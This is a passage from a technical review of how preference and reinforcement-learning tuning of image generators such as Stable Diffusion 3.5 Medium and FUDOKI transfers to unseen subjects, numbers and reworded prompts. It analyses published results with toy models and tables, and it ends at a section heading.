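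The formula for the ideal distribution of cat images doesn't depend on wolf prompts. A generator with separate weights for every prompt could reach that distribution without changing its wolf images. If wolf prompts aren't in the training set, neither the reward nor the penalty covers them, so every distribution of wolf images does equally well in training. The penalty therefore doesn't directly keep those images close to the base model's. Any change in them is a side effect of the weights and internal features that the generator uses for both animals.

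Black and colleagues give an example in which a model appears to have needed training on other prompts to improve on one. They trained it on prompts involving 45 animals and three activities, rewarding images that matched the prompt. The base model never succeeded with "a dolphin riding a bike", but its images for that prompt improved during training. They argue that this could have happened only if the model learned from the other prompts. However, they did not check this by training on the dolphin prompt alone, and their reward gave partial credit, so an image of a dolphin near a bicycle might have provided some signal.

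### A toy model of transfer

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose the generator's tendency to paint a subject rather than photograph it depends on three features:

tendency = w₁ × constant + w₂ × animal + w₃ × object.

The constant is 1 for every prompt. A cat and a wolf both have the features (1, 1, 0), and a toaster has (1, 0, 1). A rater prefers a painted cat to a photographed one, and training raises the cat's tendency with a step of size 1. The step adds the cat's features to the weights, so w₁ and w₂ each rise by 1.

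| Prompt | Constant | Animal | Object | Change after one update on "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 0 | +2 |
| Wolf | 1 | 1 | 0 | +2 |
| Toaster | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

The output for the wolf prompt changes as much as the output for the cat prompt because the model represents both with the same features. The toaster prompt shares only the constant feature with the cat prompt, so its output changes half as much. In general, the change for any prompt is the step size multiplied by the dot product of its features and the training prompt's features. A similar rule holds for a small update to a real network, with each prompt's features replaced by a list of how strongly each weight affects the output for that prompt.

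Now suppose the rater likes painted animals but wants toasters to look like photographs. The update on the cat still moves the toaster 1 unit towards painting, although nobody judged a toaster. This unwanted change comes from the same mechanism as the welcome change in the wolf.

A single judgement against a painted toaster, with the same step size, would subtract (1, 0, 1) from the weights, leaving (0, 1, −1). The cat and wolf would then score +1 and the toaster −1, as the rater wanted.

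The variety of the training prompts also matters. A landscape has only the constant feature, (1, 0, 0). Two updates on the cat raise the cat by 4 and the landscape by 2, so the retained gain is 50%. One update on the cat and one on the toaster raise each of them by 3 and the landscape by 2, so the retained gain is 67%. With varied prompts, more of the change goes into the part that all prompts share, which helps if the rater's taste is general but spreads the error further if it isn't.

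### Three explanations of transfer

The toy model does not settle what the shared features in a real generator are. There are at least three explanations of what preference training changes, and they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What training changes | Prediction for new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Shared concept | A feature that many prompts use, such as "four" or "green" | Prompts that use the concept improve, and others change little |
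| Global style shift | The general look of the pictures | All pictures change in the same visible way, whether or not anyone wants it |
| Existing ability | How often the model does something it could already do | Gains appear where the base model sometimes succeeds, and enough attempts by the base model match the tuned one |

More than one of these explanations can be true. For instance, a model might already be able to draw four of something, and training might strengthen its concept of "four" so that it succeeds more often.

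Some of Fan and colleagues' results are consistent with training changing a concept that several prompts share. They tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 to raise its ImageReward, using a single training prompt at a time. Training on "Four wolves in the park" improved images for "Four birds in the park", and training on a green rabbit improved images of a green cat, though they show this only in sample pictures. There is also evidence that generators contain concepts that prompts could share. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) cites work that found internal units for layout, lighting and the presence of objects. Researchers could change pictures by adjusting such features, but this doesn't show that preference training acts on them.

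Other results look more like a style shift. In the experiment with the dolphin, nearly all the pictures became more like cartoons, although the reward was for matching the prompt. Black and colleagues suggest that the base model may have learned to associate animals doing human activities with illustrations, or that simple cartoons may have been easier to recognise for the model that described the pictures for the reward. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) shows pictures from late in training that drift towards animation and contain people nobody requested.

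*You Only Look One Step* (2025) describes reward training with low-rank adapters (LoRAs), which are small sets of extra weights added to a frozen model. Adapters trained on simple prompts carried their styles over to new subjects. Combining an adapter trained for the LAION aesthetic score with one trained for HPS v2 mixed their styles. The evidence consists of sample pictures.

In another experiment by Fan and colleagues, the base model tended to respond to the prompt "Four roses" with pictures related to whiskey, because a whiskey brand has that name. After training on this prompt, it drew the flowers, and its average ImageReward rose from −0.52 to 1.12. The base model had learned from a vast collection of web images and could presumably draw roses already, so training probably changed how it interpreted the prompt rather than its ability to draw them.

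### One internal shift for every prompt

Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*. They measured how much of a tuned model's gain they could reproduce by making the same change for every prompt. They froze the base model and added fixed lists of numbers, called steering vectors, to its activations, the intermediate values passed between layers. The vectors differ between layers and between early and late denoising steps, among other things, but are the same for every prompt, starting noise and position in the picture.

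For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the steering vectors contain 288,768 numbers, while the LoRA from reinforcement learning contains 18.8 million. Meral and colleagues fitted these vectors to make the steered model's velocities match the tuned model's as closely as possible, without using the reward. On test prompts, steering recovered between 90.0% and 96.3% of the reward gain of six tuned image models. The rewards included PickScore, GenEval and the accuracy of text in the images. Random vectors of the same length lowered PickScore by 4.7 points, while the fitted ones raised it by 1.4.

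This result helps to explain why transfer is so common, because a change that is the same for every prompt also applies to new ones. Such a change corresponds roughly to the constant feature in the toy model. But the same change inside the network can affect different pictures differently. The same vectors helped the frozen model to write different words for different prompts. When Meral and colleagues applied one colour and tone adjustment to all the base model's pictures, they recovered only 8% of the PickScore gain.

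A constant shift can have different effects because the frozen layers combine it with information from the prompt. Much of this happens in attention, the operation through which each part of the picture takes in information from the words and from other parts of the picture. Suppose one part gives the words a share m of its attention. If everything else stays fixed, shifting the words' keys (the numbers used to match them to parts of the picture) by a constant δ changes the odds to

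m′ / (1 − m′) = m / (1 − m) × exp(q · δ / √d),

where q is the list of numbers that this part of the picture uses for matching, and d is its length. Since q depends on the prompt and the position, the same δ can double the odds in one place and halve them in another. A share of 20% would then become 33% in the first case and 11% in the second.

Meral and colleagues tested this route by replacing the information the picture receives about the words with information from the unsteered base model. Only 20.5% of the steering gain on written text and 10.5% of the gain on PickScore remained. In the models tuned by reinforcement learning, 26.4% and 24.5% of the gains remained, so reinforcement learning seems to act largely through the same route.

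Tuning also changed the general style of the images. The model tuned on PickScore kept only 55% of the base model's colour variation and 52% of its variety among images for the same prompt, and steering reproduced both losses almost exactly. Even with an empty prompt, the tuned model kept only 85% of the original variety.

Training on some rewards may change the model more uniformly than training on others. The simplest steering vector is the average difference between the activations of the tuned and base models. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, adding this average recovered 61% of the PickScore gain (71% for a version trained without a KL penalty), but only 21.5% of the gain on written text and 12.2% of the gain on GenEval. A constant shift could also produce most of the text and GenEval gains, but Meral and colleagues had to find it by fitting it to the model's output.

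Steering vectors can also be trained without an already tuned model to imitate. When Meral and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with the vectors as the only trainable part, the gains were 103.6% of those from ordinary tuning on PickScore and 104.6% on written text. Steering worked less well for teaching a new subject from example pictures with DreamBooth. For six fictional people, it recovered 68% to 83% of the gain in likeness, and a LoRA of the same size recovered more. Reinforcement learning may therefore rely mainly on what the base model can already compute, while learning a new face requires new information.

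In these experiments, a constant shift was enough to produce most of the gain, but the original training may also have changed the model in other ways. Most of the test prompts resembled those used to fit the shift, so the high recovery rates do not show how well it works on very different subjects or other kinds of image.

### Could the base model already do it?

Researchers can test the existing-ability explanation by giving the base model more attempts. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, Bhatnagar (2026) compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a version tuned on GenEval, using 398 new prompts in the GenEval style. Two automatic judges both accepted the base model's picture 41.2% of the time and the tuned model's 68.0% of the time. Given a perfect way to choose the best picture, the base model needed about seven or eight attempts to match one by the tuned model.

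This average combines very different results for two kinds of prompt. On the 319 prompts that did not specify a position, a single picture from the tuned model was correct about as often as people found a correct one among the base model's first three. On the 79 prompts that specified a position, such as one object to the left of another, a single picture from the tuned model was correct for 92.4% of prompts, while people found a correct one among eight of the base model's attempts for only 51.9%.

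Within 128 attempts per prompt, the tuned model solved 20 prompts that the base model did not, and the base model solved 3 that the tuned model did not. Given 1,024 attempts per prompt, the base model solved 10 of those 20. Eight of the other ten combined a position with unusual colours, as in "a photo of a green laptop left of a pink pizza". Training therefore made occasional successes more frequent for most prompts, but the base model had no observed successes on a few.

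The KL formula gives a more exact version of this test. If a correct picture earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the optimum multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β) on every training prompt. Bhatnagar tested whether the odds also rose by a uniform factor on new prompts. They rose about sixfold on average, but applying one factor to every prompt would give a success rate of 61.5%, below the actual 68.0%, and sampling noise could not explain 69% of the variation between prompts. A factor of six would raise a success rate of 1% only to about 6%, yet the gains were larger where the base model was weaker. This is possibly because difficult prompts benefit from what the network learns on easier ones, which the formula leaves out because it treats each prompt separately.

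This doesn't contradict the finding that a constant internal shift is enough, since such a shift can affect different prompts very differently. Meral and colleagues also tested steering on 146 cases in which the base model had failed a GenEval prompt from three different starting noises. From a fourth starting noise, the base model succeeded in 14.9% of these cases. The tuned model's success rate was 64 percentage points higher, and steering recovered 97.7% of that gain. The frozen weights can therefore produce correct images that the base model rarely produces without steering. The same may be true for the ten prompts that the base model failed 1,024 times, and steering it on those prompts would be a good test.

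For 33 prompts where tuning had produced large gains, Bhatnagar also switched between the two models partway through making a picture. Using the tuned model for the first 8 of 40 steps and the base model for the rest kept 89% of the gain, while the reverse order kept 30%. The early steps settle a picture's layout, and the later ones fill in its details. Training on GenEval therefore seems to have mainly changed how the model arranges objects, which is hard to explain as a shift in surface style.

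### The parallel with language models

Black and colleagues compared their results with a finding that training language models to follow instructions, almost entirely in English, also improved their performance in other languages. Later work on language models suggests that the training method affects what carries over. *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs preserves earlier knowledge better than training on fixed examples, possibly because it favours solutions closer to the original model. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) reports that copying activations from a few middle layers of a preference-tuned Llama model into its base model made the preferred behaviour more common, much as steering does for images. The underlying weight changes can be less concentrated,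 as *What Broke & Why* (2026) found tiny shifts spread across the network in one language model. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics strengthened and diversified the models' internal activity, while DPO had weaker or inconsistent effects. Meral and colleagues did not test any image generator tuned with DPO, so it is unknown whether a constant shift would also explain DPO's gains.

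## Transfer to new subjects, objects and numbers

An improvement can carry over to new prompts because the generator uses the same weights for every prompt, but only experiments can show how much of it carries over. Researchers have tested this with new animals, new household objects, larger numbers and more complicated prompts.

### From 45 animals to other animals and objects

Black and colleagues ran the first clear test in 2023. They tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 to raise the LAION aesthetic score of its pictures of 45 animals. During training, they tracked the score on two lists of prompts they had not trained on: 38 other animals, and 50 ordinary objects such as a chair and a coffee cup. They plot the results as curves and describe the transfer as very good for the unseen animals and weaker for the objects.

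One would expect this order if transfer depends on shared features, since a new animal has more in common with the training animals than a coffee cup does. But the 45 training animals already varied widely, and included ants, sharks, snakes, ducks and gorillas. The capybara was new, but the training list included other rodents, such as the squirrel, mouse and rat. Training only on mammals and then testing on insects would have been a harder test of transfer.

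The test also used the same aesthetic predictor as the training. This predictor gives artwork higher scores, so drawing a toaster in the tuned model's artistic style would probably raise its score. The curves therefore show that the effect of training extends to toasters, but not whether the model learned what makes an image beautiful or a drawing style.

In a second experiment, Black and colleagues rewarded pictures for matching the prompt. They combined the 45 animals with three activities (riding a bike, playing chess and washing dishes) to make 135 training prompts. A vision-language model, LLaVA, described each picture, and the reward measured how much of the prompt's meaning the description covered. After training, the generator also made better pictures for "a capybara washing dishes" (a new animal) and "a duck taking an exam" (a new activity). Black and colleagues show only sample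 pictures for new activities and report no success rate.

The 135 training prompts included "a dolphin riding a bike", which the base model never drew correctly. Black and colleagues argue that its pictures improved only because of the other prompts. If so, training on some prompts can improve the pictures for others in the training set, but this is a weaker result than success on a prompt left out of training.

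Fan and colleagues mostly trained a separate model for each prompt, so their examples of transfer, such as training on four wolves improving images of four birds, start from a single prompt. Black and colleagues trained one model on four of the same prompts, which concern colour, number, a combination of two animals, and location. It achieved a higher ImageReward on all four than Fan and colleagues had reported for their separate models, so training on the prompts together didn't obviously worsen the results for any of them. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, however, because Black and colleagues used a different learning rate and no penalty for moving away from the base model.

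### New classes of object

Later experiments report success rates for both the base and tuned models on the same new prompts, which makes the gain much easier to judge. GenEval uses 80 classes of object. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on prompts built from 60 of them and tested it on prompts built from the other 20. In *dFlowGRPO*, Wan, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) used a similar split for FUDOKI, a different type of generator.

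FUDOKI represents a picture as 576 tokens, each chosen from a fixed vocabulary. It starts from random tokens and replaces some at each step, instead of gradually removing noise from a continuous image. The probability of a whole step is the product of 576 token probabilities, so if every token became 1% more likely, the product would grow about 300-fold, which would make reinforcement learning unstable. Wan and colleagues therefore take the 576th root of the change, which in this example brings it back to 1%, and otherwise train much as Liu and colleagues do.

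The table shows the share of correct pictures for the 20 held-out classes, before and after tuning.

| Task | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | FUDOKI |
|---|---|---|
| One object | 96% → 100% | 74% → 76% |
| Two objects | 73% → 94% | 46% → 78% |
| Counting | 53% → 86% | 66% → 82% |
| Colour | 87% → 97% | 72% → 79% |
| Position | 26% → 84% | 32% → 71% |
| Two objects with a colour each | 47% → 77% | 56% → 76% |
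| Overall | 64% → 90% | 56% → 77% |

Both models improved on every task, and most on position. This makes sense, because "left of" requires nearly the same arrangement whichever two objects are involved. For their main run, Liu and colleagues had also chosen more training prompts about position than about anything else, because the base model was so poor at it.

Comparing these results with each model's ordinary GenEval run, which used all 80 classes, gives an estimate of how much of the gain was retained. Stable Diffusion gained 32 points in the ordinary run and 26 on the held-out classes, about 81% as much. FUDOKI gained 32 and 21 points, or about 66%. FUDOKI's ordinary gain varied a little when Wan and colleagues repeated the evaluation with other random seeds, which would put its ratio anywhere between 64% and 71%. Both percentages are also approximate because the two gains in each ratio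 come from different training runs, and neither team reports how the model trained on 60 classes scored on those same 60.

FUDOKI's result for one object helps to show what carried over. Its success rate on the held-out classes rose only from 73.75% to 76.25%. These figures would fit a test of 80 pictures, four for each of the 20 classes, in which case tuning added two correct pictures. On two objects, by contrast, the model gained 32 points. Training on other objects taught FUDOKI a good deal about combining and arranging things, but apparently little about drawing an object it had trouble with. (Some of the failures may be the detector's, if it did not recognise an object that FUDOKI had drawn.)

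Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium had no such difficulty, since it already drew the held-out objects correctly 96% of the time. Those objects were new only to the preference training, and the same is surely true of Black and colleagues' toasters and coffee cups. These experiments therefore test whether an improvement carries over to other things the generator can already draw, which is the relevant question for most users because most prompts ask for familiar things. Testing whether a tuned preference also applies to something the model has only just learned to draw would require invented objects or products released after the base model's training.

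Another limitation is that GenEval's detector supplied both the training reward and the test score. If the detector recognises objects more easily when they are large, separate and seen from the front, a model could learn to arrange every object that way. Its score would then rise on the held-out classes too, even if people did not find the pictures more faithful. Testing on held-out classes would not reveal this bias, because it would affect all classes alike.

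### From two, three and four to five and six

Liu and colleagues also tested new numbers. They trained the model to draw two, three or four objects and then asked for five or six. The share of correct pictures rose from 13% to 48%.

Whether numbers transfer less well than objects depends on the measure of improvement. The table compares three counting tests of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The fourth column gives the share of the base model's failures that tuning removed, and the last gives the change in the odds (successes divided by failures).

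| Counting test | Correct pictures | Gain in points | Failures removed | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GenEval prompts | 50% → 95% | 45 | 90% | 19 |
| Objects from held-out classes | 53% → 86% | 33 | 70% | 5.4 |
| Five or six objects | 13% → 48% | 35 | 40% | 6.2 |

The model gained slightly more points on new numbers than on new object classes, and the change in the odds was similar. But the tuned model still failed on more than half the prompts for five or six objects, compared with only one in seven for new object classes, because the base model had been much worse at new numbers.

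Given this gain, training must have changed something more general than the model's separate concepts of "two", "three" and "four", because strengthening only those should have done little for five. The model may have learned to follow number words more closely, or to keep objects apart so that none merge or hide behind others, which would help with any number. But a model that had learned to count in general should do almost as well with five objects as with four, and 48% is far short of that.

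The scoring may make the result look worse than it is. During training, Liu and colleagues gave partial credit according to

reward = 1 − |number drawn − number requested| / number requested,

so a picture with three giraffes instead of four earned 0.75. The GenEval test gives no such credit, and a picture with five giraffes instead of six counts as a complete failure. The tuned model may often have been off by one where the base model was off by three. It is also harder for a detector to count six objects than two, because they are smaller and overlap more. Liu and colleagues give a single figure for five and six together, so it is unclear how quickly accuracy falls as the number grows. Separate results for five, six, eight and ten, with the average size of the error, would show whether the skill fades gradually or stops soon after the largest number in training.

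### New words and new sorts of request

In a different experiment, Liu and colleagues trained the model to write text on signs. The language model GPT-4o wrote 20,000 training prompts and 1,000 test prompts, each requesting a sign with specific text. The reward is 1 minus the share of characters that would need correcting to match the requested text. A sign reading "OPFN" instead of "OPEN" needs one correction in four characters, so it scores 0.75. On the test prompts, the average reward rose from 0.59 to 0.92. The model had clearly not just memorised its training signs, though with 20,000 of them, most of the letters and many of the words in the test would have appeared in training.

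T2I-CompBench++ is a wider test because some of its prompts concern qualities that the GenEval training did not cover. Liu and colleagues ran their GenEval-tuned model on it without further training. The score for the position of objects almost doubled, from 0.285 to 0.545. Colour rose from 0.799 to 0.838, number from 0.593 to 0.675, and depth relations, such as one object being in front of another, from 0.374 to 0.447. Among the qualities not covered in training, shape rose from 0.567 to 0.613 and texture fell slightly, from 0.734 to 0.724.

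Liu and colleagues present these gains as evidence of generalisation, because the benchmark's objects and relationships differ substantially from those in training. Wan and colleagues, who found similar gains for FUDOKI, point out that some of the benchmark's categories, including colour, position and number, resemble the GenEval training prompts. The size of the gains mostly supports Wan and colleagues, since position improved most in both training and testing. But resemblance cannot explain all of the gains, because FUDOKI also improved on shape (from 0.349 to 0.394) and texture (from 0.430 to 0.507). Perhaps FUDOKI, as the weaker base model, had more to gain from any training that made it follow prompts more closely.

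For relations other than position, such as a person holding something, the scores barely moved, with Stable Diffusion going from 0.315 to 0.320. But this part of the benchmark hardly separates any of the models. The untuned Stable Diffusion and two quite different generators in Liu and colleagues' comparison all scored between 0.312 and 0.315, so the small change doesn't rule out transfer.

### From simple prompts to complex ones

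Ren and colleagues tested a larger change in prompts, from the 45 animals used in training to 500 complex prompts written by Pick-a-Pic users. They used several training methods and five rewards, so their results also show whether transfer depends on the method or the reward.

Their own method is a version of DPO that compares pictures while they are still noisy. D3PO, HERO's rival in the test on hands, generates two complete pictures, finds out which one is better, and then treats every step on the way to the better picture as better too. Ren and colleagues see two problems with this. A step can be good even if later steps spoil the picture. And because the two pictures develop separately, each step in the comparison starts from a different noisy image. If the network responds to both in roughly the same way, training pushes its prediction in the direction

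(better next image − worse next image) + (prediction on the worse path − prediction on the better path).

The first part points towards the better image, but the second points towards the worse path and cancels some of the benefit.

Ren and colleagues therefore produce both candidates from the same noisy image. The two predictions are then identical, so the second part disappears. To compare the candidates, the program removes all the predicted noise from each in a single step and scores the resulting rough pictures. Training makes the better candidate more likely and the worse one less likely, and generation then continues from the better one. A stronger variant also nudges the better candidate in the direction that would raise its reward.

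The table shows how much each method raised the reward above the base model's, first on the animals and then on the complex prompts, with the retained gain in brackets. All the figures are calculated from the average scores that Ren and colleagues report. The column for their method is for the basic version, without the nudge.

| Reward used in training and testing | DDPO | D3PO | Ren and colleagues |
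|---|---|---|---|
| Small file size | 68.1 → 49.0 (72%) | 76.2 → 60.0 (79%) | 98.8 → 91.6 (93%) |
| HPS v2 | 0.49 → 0.45 (92%) | 0.29 → 0.30 (103%) | 0.86 → 0.85 (99%) |
| LAION aesthetic score | 0.78 → 0.25 (32%) | 0.67 → 0.45 (67%) | 0.87 → 0.57 (66%) |
| ImageReward | 0.34 → 0.10 (29%) | 0.30 → 0.15 (50%) | 0.55 → 0.15 (27%) |
| PickScore | 0.04 → 0.00 (0%) | 0.20 → 0.03 (15%) | 0.14 → 0.11 (79%) |

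Training for smaller files transferred well with every method. Black and colleagues, who used the same reward, found that a generator can make files smaller by removing backgrounds and smoothing what is left, which works for a castle as well as for a cat. Small file size is not a human preference, but this result shows how well a change can transfer when it has little to do with the subject.

The human-preference rewards don't follow such a simple rule. ImageReward considers the prompt, so one might expect it to transfer less well than the aesthetic score, which doesn't, and it lost at least half its gain with all three methods. But HPS v2 also considers the prompt, and it lost almost nothing. Most of PickScore's gains were too small to begin with to say much about how well they transfer.

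The training method also made a difference. For the aesthetic score, DDPO gained more than D3PO on the animals but about half as much as D3PO on the complex prompts. Ren and colleagues' better training steps produced larger gains than D3PO on both sets, but almost exactly the same share of the gain carried over from the animals to the complex prompts. These comparisons come from Ren and colleagues, who took most of the settings for DDPO and D3PO from the work on D3PO, so DDPO might have done better with settings of its own.

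Training can raise scores on the training subjects while lowering them on other prompts. Step-aware preference optimization, the earlier method whose small aesthetic gains carried over in full, raised PickScore by 0.18 on the animals but lowered it by 0.58 on the complex prompts.

All these scores for new prompts come from the reward that the model was trained to raise. Ren and colleagues also used other scorers and asked ten people to compare pictures, but they did both only for the animal prompts used in training. We therefore don't know whether people would have preferred the tuned model's pictures of robots and castles.

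Liu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to raise its PickScore, a learned measure of human preference. The score rose from 21.72 to 23.31 on test prompts like those used in training, and from 22.34 to 23.53 on DrawBench, a separate collection of varied prompts. The gain on DrawBench was about 75% as large (1.19 against 1.59). Other measures also rose on DrawBench: ImageReward from 0.87 to 1.28, the LAION aesthetic score from 5.39 to 5.92, and DeQA, which scores technical image quality, from 4.07 to 4.22. This is better evidence that a learned human preference can carry over to new prompts, although Liu and colleagues note that PickScore probably overlaps with the other measures.

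Results were less encouraging on longer prompts. Wan and colleagues tuned FUDOKI on PickScore, which raised its PickScore from 20.87 to 23.00 on PickScore's own test prompts. On DPG-Bench, whose prompts are longer and more complex, the tuned model's overall score rose only from 77.95 to 78.77, and its scores for all five categories of detail fell slightly. A version tuned on GenEval scored 77.86, about the same as the base model. Wan and colleagues suggest that the length and complexity of the prompts may be the main reason. The change of metric could also have contributed, at least for the PickScore model, because DPG-Bench measures whether the picture contains what the prompt describes, while PickScore also measures visual appeal.

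### A few dozen prompts or more than a million

*PRDP* (2024) claims that earlier reinforcement-learning methods failed on complex unseen prompts because they were unstable in large-scale training. Its own method was trained on more than 100,000 prompts, over 2,000 times as many as the 45 animals. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) used 1.5 million.

Ren and colleagues' results support part of this criticism. Training on the 45 animals with DDPO did not raise PickScore on complex prompts and raised ImageReward by only 0.10. It did improve the aesthetic score and HPS v2, so "failed" is too strong for narrow training in general. It would be more serious if developers could not fix the weak transfer simply by giving the same method more prompts.

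This may be partly because of how DDPO adjusts its rewards. Black and colleagues compare each picture's reward with a running average for the same prompt. With 45 prompts and 256 pictures in a batch, each prompt appears five or six times per batch, which keeps its average up to date. With 100,000 prompts, each would appear about once every 390 batches. Its average would then be based on one or two pictures from a model that had since changed, or on none. A run of 50,000 pictures, roughly the scale of their experiments, would never include most of the prompts.

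GRPO doesn't need prompts to repeat, because it generates a group of pictures for each prompt and compares them with each other. Wan and colleagues used 24 pictures per prompt. Because each prompt needs many more pictures, the same amount of computing covers fewer prompts.

Training on more prompts should help with new ones for two reasons. Varied prompts make it more likely that a change to the model improves pictures of all kinds, instead of only pictures of animals, for example. They also leave fewer prompts that are really new, because a set of 1.5 million training prompts will often contain something close to whatever a user types. The user gets a better picture in both cases, but only the first is generalisation in the sense of carrying a preference over to something different. A high score on randomly chosen held-out prompts could come from either. A developer could tell them apart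 by removing a whole subject from the training data, such as every prompt that mentions a vehicle, and testing the tuned model on that subject.

The existing studies cannot show how much the number of prompts matters, because they also differ in the generator, the reward and the algorithm. A fair comparison would keep these and the total number of training pictures fixed, and vary only the number of prompts, using, say, 45, 4,500 and 450,000. If training on 45 prompts worked nearly as well as training on 450,000 for a subject missing from all three sets, small sets of human judgements would be much more useful than they now appear.

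At the pace of the researcher in McAllister and colleagues' trial, judging one pair of pictures for each of 1.5 million prompts would take 1,875 hours, nearly a year of full-time work. Training needs many pictures for each prompt, so training on a broad range of prompts in practice requires a reward model. The reward model, instead of the generator, then has to extend preferences from a few subjects to all the others.

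## Transfer to reworded prompts and other prompt styles

A model that has learned to draw the right number of things should manage both "a photo of four giraffes" and "four giraffes standing side by side, photographed in daylight". However, preference training often uses prompts that request different things but follow only a few patterns of wording. Liu and colleagues produced their GenEval training prompts from the benchmark's own templates, and every prompt in their text-writing task began with "A sign that says".

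### Rewriting the test prompts

In *PromptRL*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used Qwen-2.5-VL, a language model that can also process images, to rewrite the test prompts. They compared a base model and two tuned models on the original and rewritten versions. One model was tuned with Flow-GRPO, Liu and colleagues' method, and the other with a newer method introduced in *DiffusionNFT* (2025).

The table gives each score on the original prompts, then on the rewritten ones. Text accuracy measures how closely the writing in a picture matches the requested words. UnifiedReward is a reward model built on a large multimodal language model. The last two columns are calculated from the scores.

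| Measure | Base model | Flow-GRPO | DiffusionNFT | Retained gain, Flow-GRPO | Retained gain, DiffusionNFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.58 → 0.63 | 0.92 → 0.81 | 0.88 → 0.77 | 53% | 47% |
| Text accuracy | 0.48 → 0.53 | 0.89 → 0.86 | 0.89 → 0.86 | 80% | 80% |
| PickScore | 22.30 → 22.34 | 23.33 → 23.13 | 23.63 → 23.21 | 77% | 65% |
| HPS | 26.95 → 27.67 | not reported | 31.78 → 30.66 | – | 62% |
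| UnifiedReward | 2.982 → 3.140 | not reported | 3.392 → 3.268 | – | 31% |

Rewriting the prompts helped the base model and hurt the tuned models on every measure. Flow-GRPO leads the base model by 0.34 on the original GenEval prompts and by 0.18 on the rewritten ones, so it retains 53% of its gain. For text accuracy, its lead shrinks only from 0.41 to 0.33.

Flow-GRPO's lead over the base model on GenEval shrank because its own score fell by 0.11 and the base model's rose by 0.05. For someone who already uses the tuned model, only the fall matters, and it raises the share of wrong pictures from 8% to 19%. But both tuned models are still clearly better than the base model on rewritten prompts.

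### Two methods with the same weakness

Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT train a generator in very different ways. Flow-GRPO makes the denoising steps behind a good picture more likely. DiffusionNFT ignores those steps and needs only finished pictures and their rewards. It makes 24 pictures for each prompt and converts each reward into a number r between 0 and 1,

r = 0.5 + 0.5 × clip((reward − average reward for the prompt) / Z, −1, 1),

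where Z sets the scale. An average picture gets 0.5. The program then adds noise to the picture, as in ordinary flow-matching training, which gives a known correct velocity v. Training reduces

r × |v₊ − v|² + (1 − r) × |v₋ − v|²,

where v₊ = (1 − β) v_old + β v_new and v₋ = (1 + β) v_old − β v_new. Here v_old is the velocity predicted by the model that made the picture, and v_new is the prediction under training.

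With β = 1, v₊ is v_new, and v₋ is its mirror image on the other side of v_old. A very good picture (r = 1) pulls v_new towards its velocity, while a very bad one (r = 0) pulls v₋ towards its velocity, which pushes v_new away. At r = 0.5 the two pulls balance, and the best prediction is the old one. *DiffusionNFT* reports that the rewards collapsed almost immediately without the part of the training objective that uses bad pictures.

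Despite these differences, both tuned models lost 0.11 on the rewritten GenEval prompts and 0.03 on the rewritten text prompts, so the algorithm is unlikely to be the main cause of the drops. The narrow wording of the original prompts is a more plausible cause, since both methods started from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and used the same GenEval and text-writing prompts.

### Have the models memorised the wording?

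The tuned models seem to have learned something general and tied part of it to the prompt template. The results support this more than the stronger conclusion of Wang and colleagues, that the models memorise superficial features of the prompts instead of understanding the visual concepts. If the models had only memorised phrasings, rewriting the prompts should have removed nearly all the gain, but about half of it survived on GenEval and more on text rendering. Flow-GRPO also succeeded with object classes kept out of training, which rules out memorising whole prompts.

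A small extension of the earlier toy model shows how this could happen. Suppose a prompt has one feature for its request, such as "four of something", and another for its template. Every training prompt has both features, (1, 1), so each update strengthens both equally. A rewritten prompt has only the request feature, (1, 0), so it receives half the change. More prompts from the same template would not help, because the two features would still always appear together. Wang and colleagues list 50,000 training prompts for the GenEval task, so a shortage of prompts is unlikely to have been the problem. Varied wording should help, as varied subjects did in the toy model, because the updates would then strengthen the request feature more than the feature for any one template.

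Rendering text in images seems to depend less on the template. Wang and colleagues also tested the tuned models on TMDB and OpenLib, two other sets of prompts for pictures containing text. Flow-GRPO scored 0.83 and 0.73, compared with 0.44 and 0.33 for an untuned model labelled "SD3 Medium". These gains of 0.39 and 0.40 are almost as large as the 0.41 on prompts like those in training, possibly because the words to be written usually stay the same when the rest of the prompt changes. A rewritten GenEval prompt may spread the number, colours and positions over a longer description.

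### Is the base model the right one?

The tuned models started from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, but the base model in the rewriting test may be a different one. Wang and colleagues label it only "SD3", and it scores 0.58 on GenEval and 0.48 on text accuracy, compared with the 0.63 and 0.59 that Liu and colleagues report for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

The test conditions could also explain the difference. Wang and colleagues generated pictures at 1024 × 1024 pixels in 20 steps. Liu and colleagues used 40 steps, and DiffusionNFT used 40 steps at 512 × 512 pixels. Flow-GRPO scored 0.92 under Wang and colleagues' conditions, compared with 0.95 in its original paper, and DiffusionNFT scored 0.88, compared with 0.94.

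A modest error in the base model's score would not change this result much. If its true score were 0.05 higher on both versions of the GenEval prompts, Flow-GRPO would keep 45% of its gain (0.13 / 0.29). If rewriting the prompts did not help the base model at all, Flow-GRPO would keep 68% (0.23 / 0.34). Flow-GRPO's fall from 0.92 to 0.81 doesn't depend on the base model.

The choice of base matters more for DiffusionNFT because it trains and runs without classifier-free guidance, which most generators use. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scores 0.63 on GenEval with guidance and only 0.24 without it, so DiffusionNFT had much more to learn than the table suggests. If the unguided model scored 0.24 on the original prompts under Wang and colleagues' conditions and 0.29 on the rewritten ones, DiffusionNFT's retained gain would be 0.48 / 0.64, or 75%. That is a better guess at how much of the training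 carried over than the table's 47%, which is more useful to someone choosing between the tuned model and the ordinary base model.

### Do the rewritten prompts ask for the same thing?

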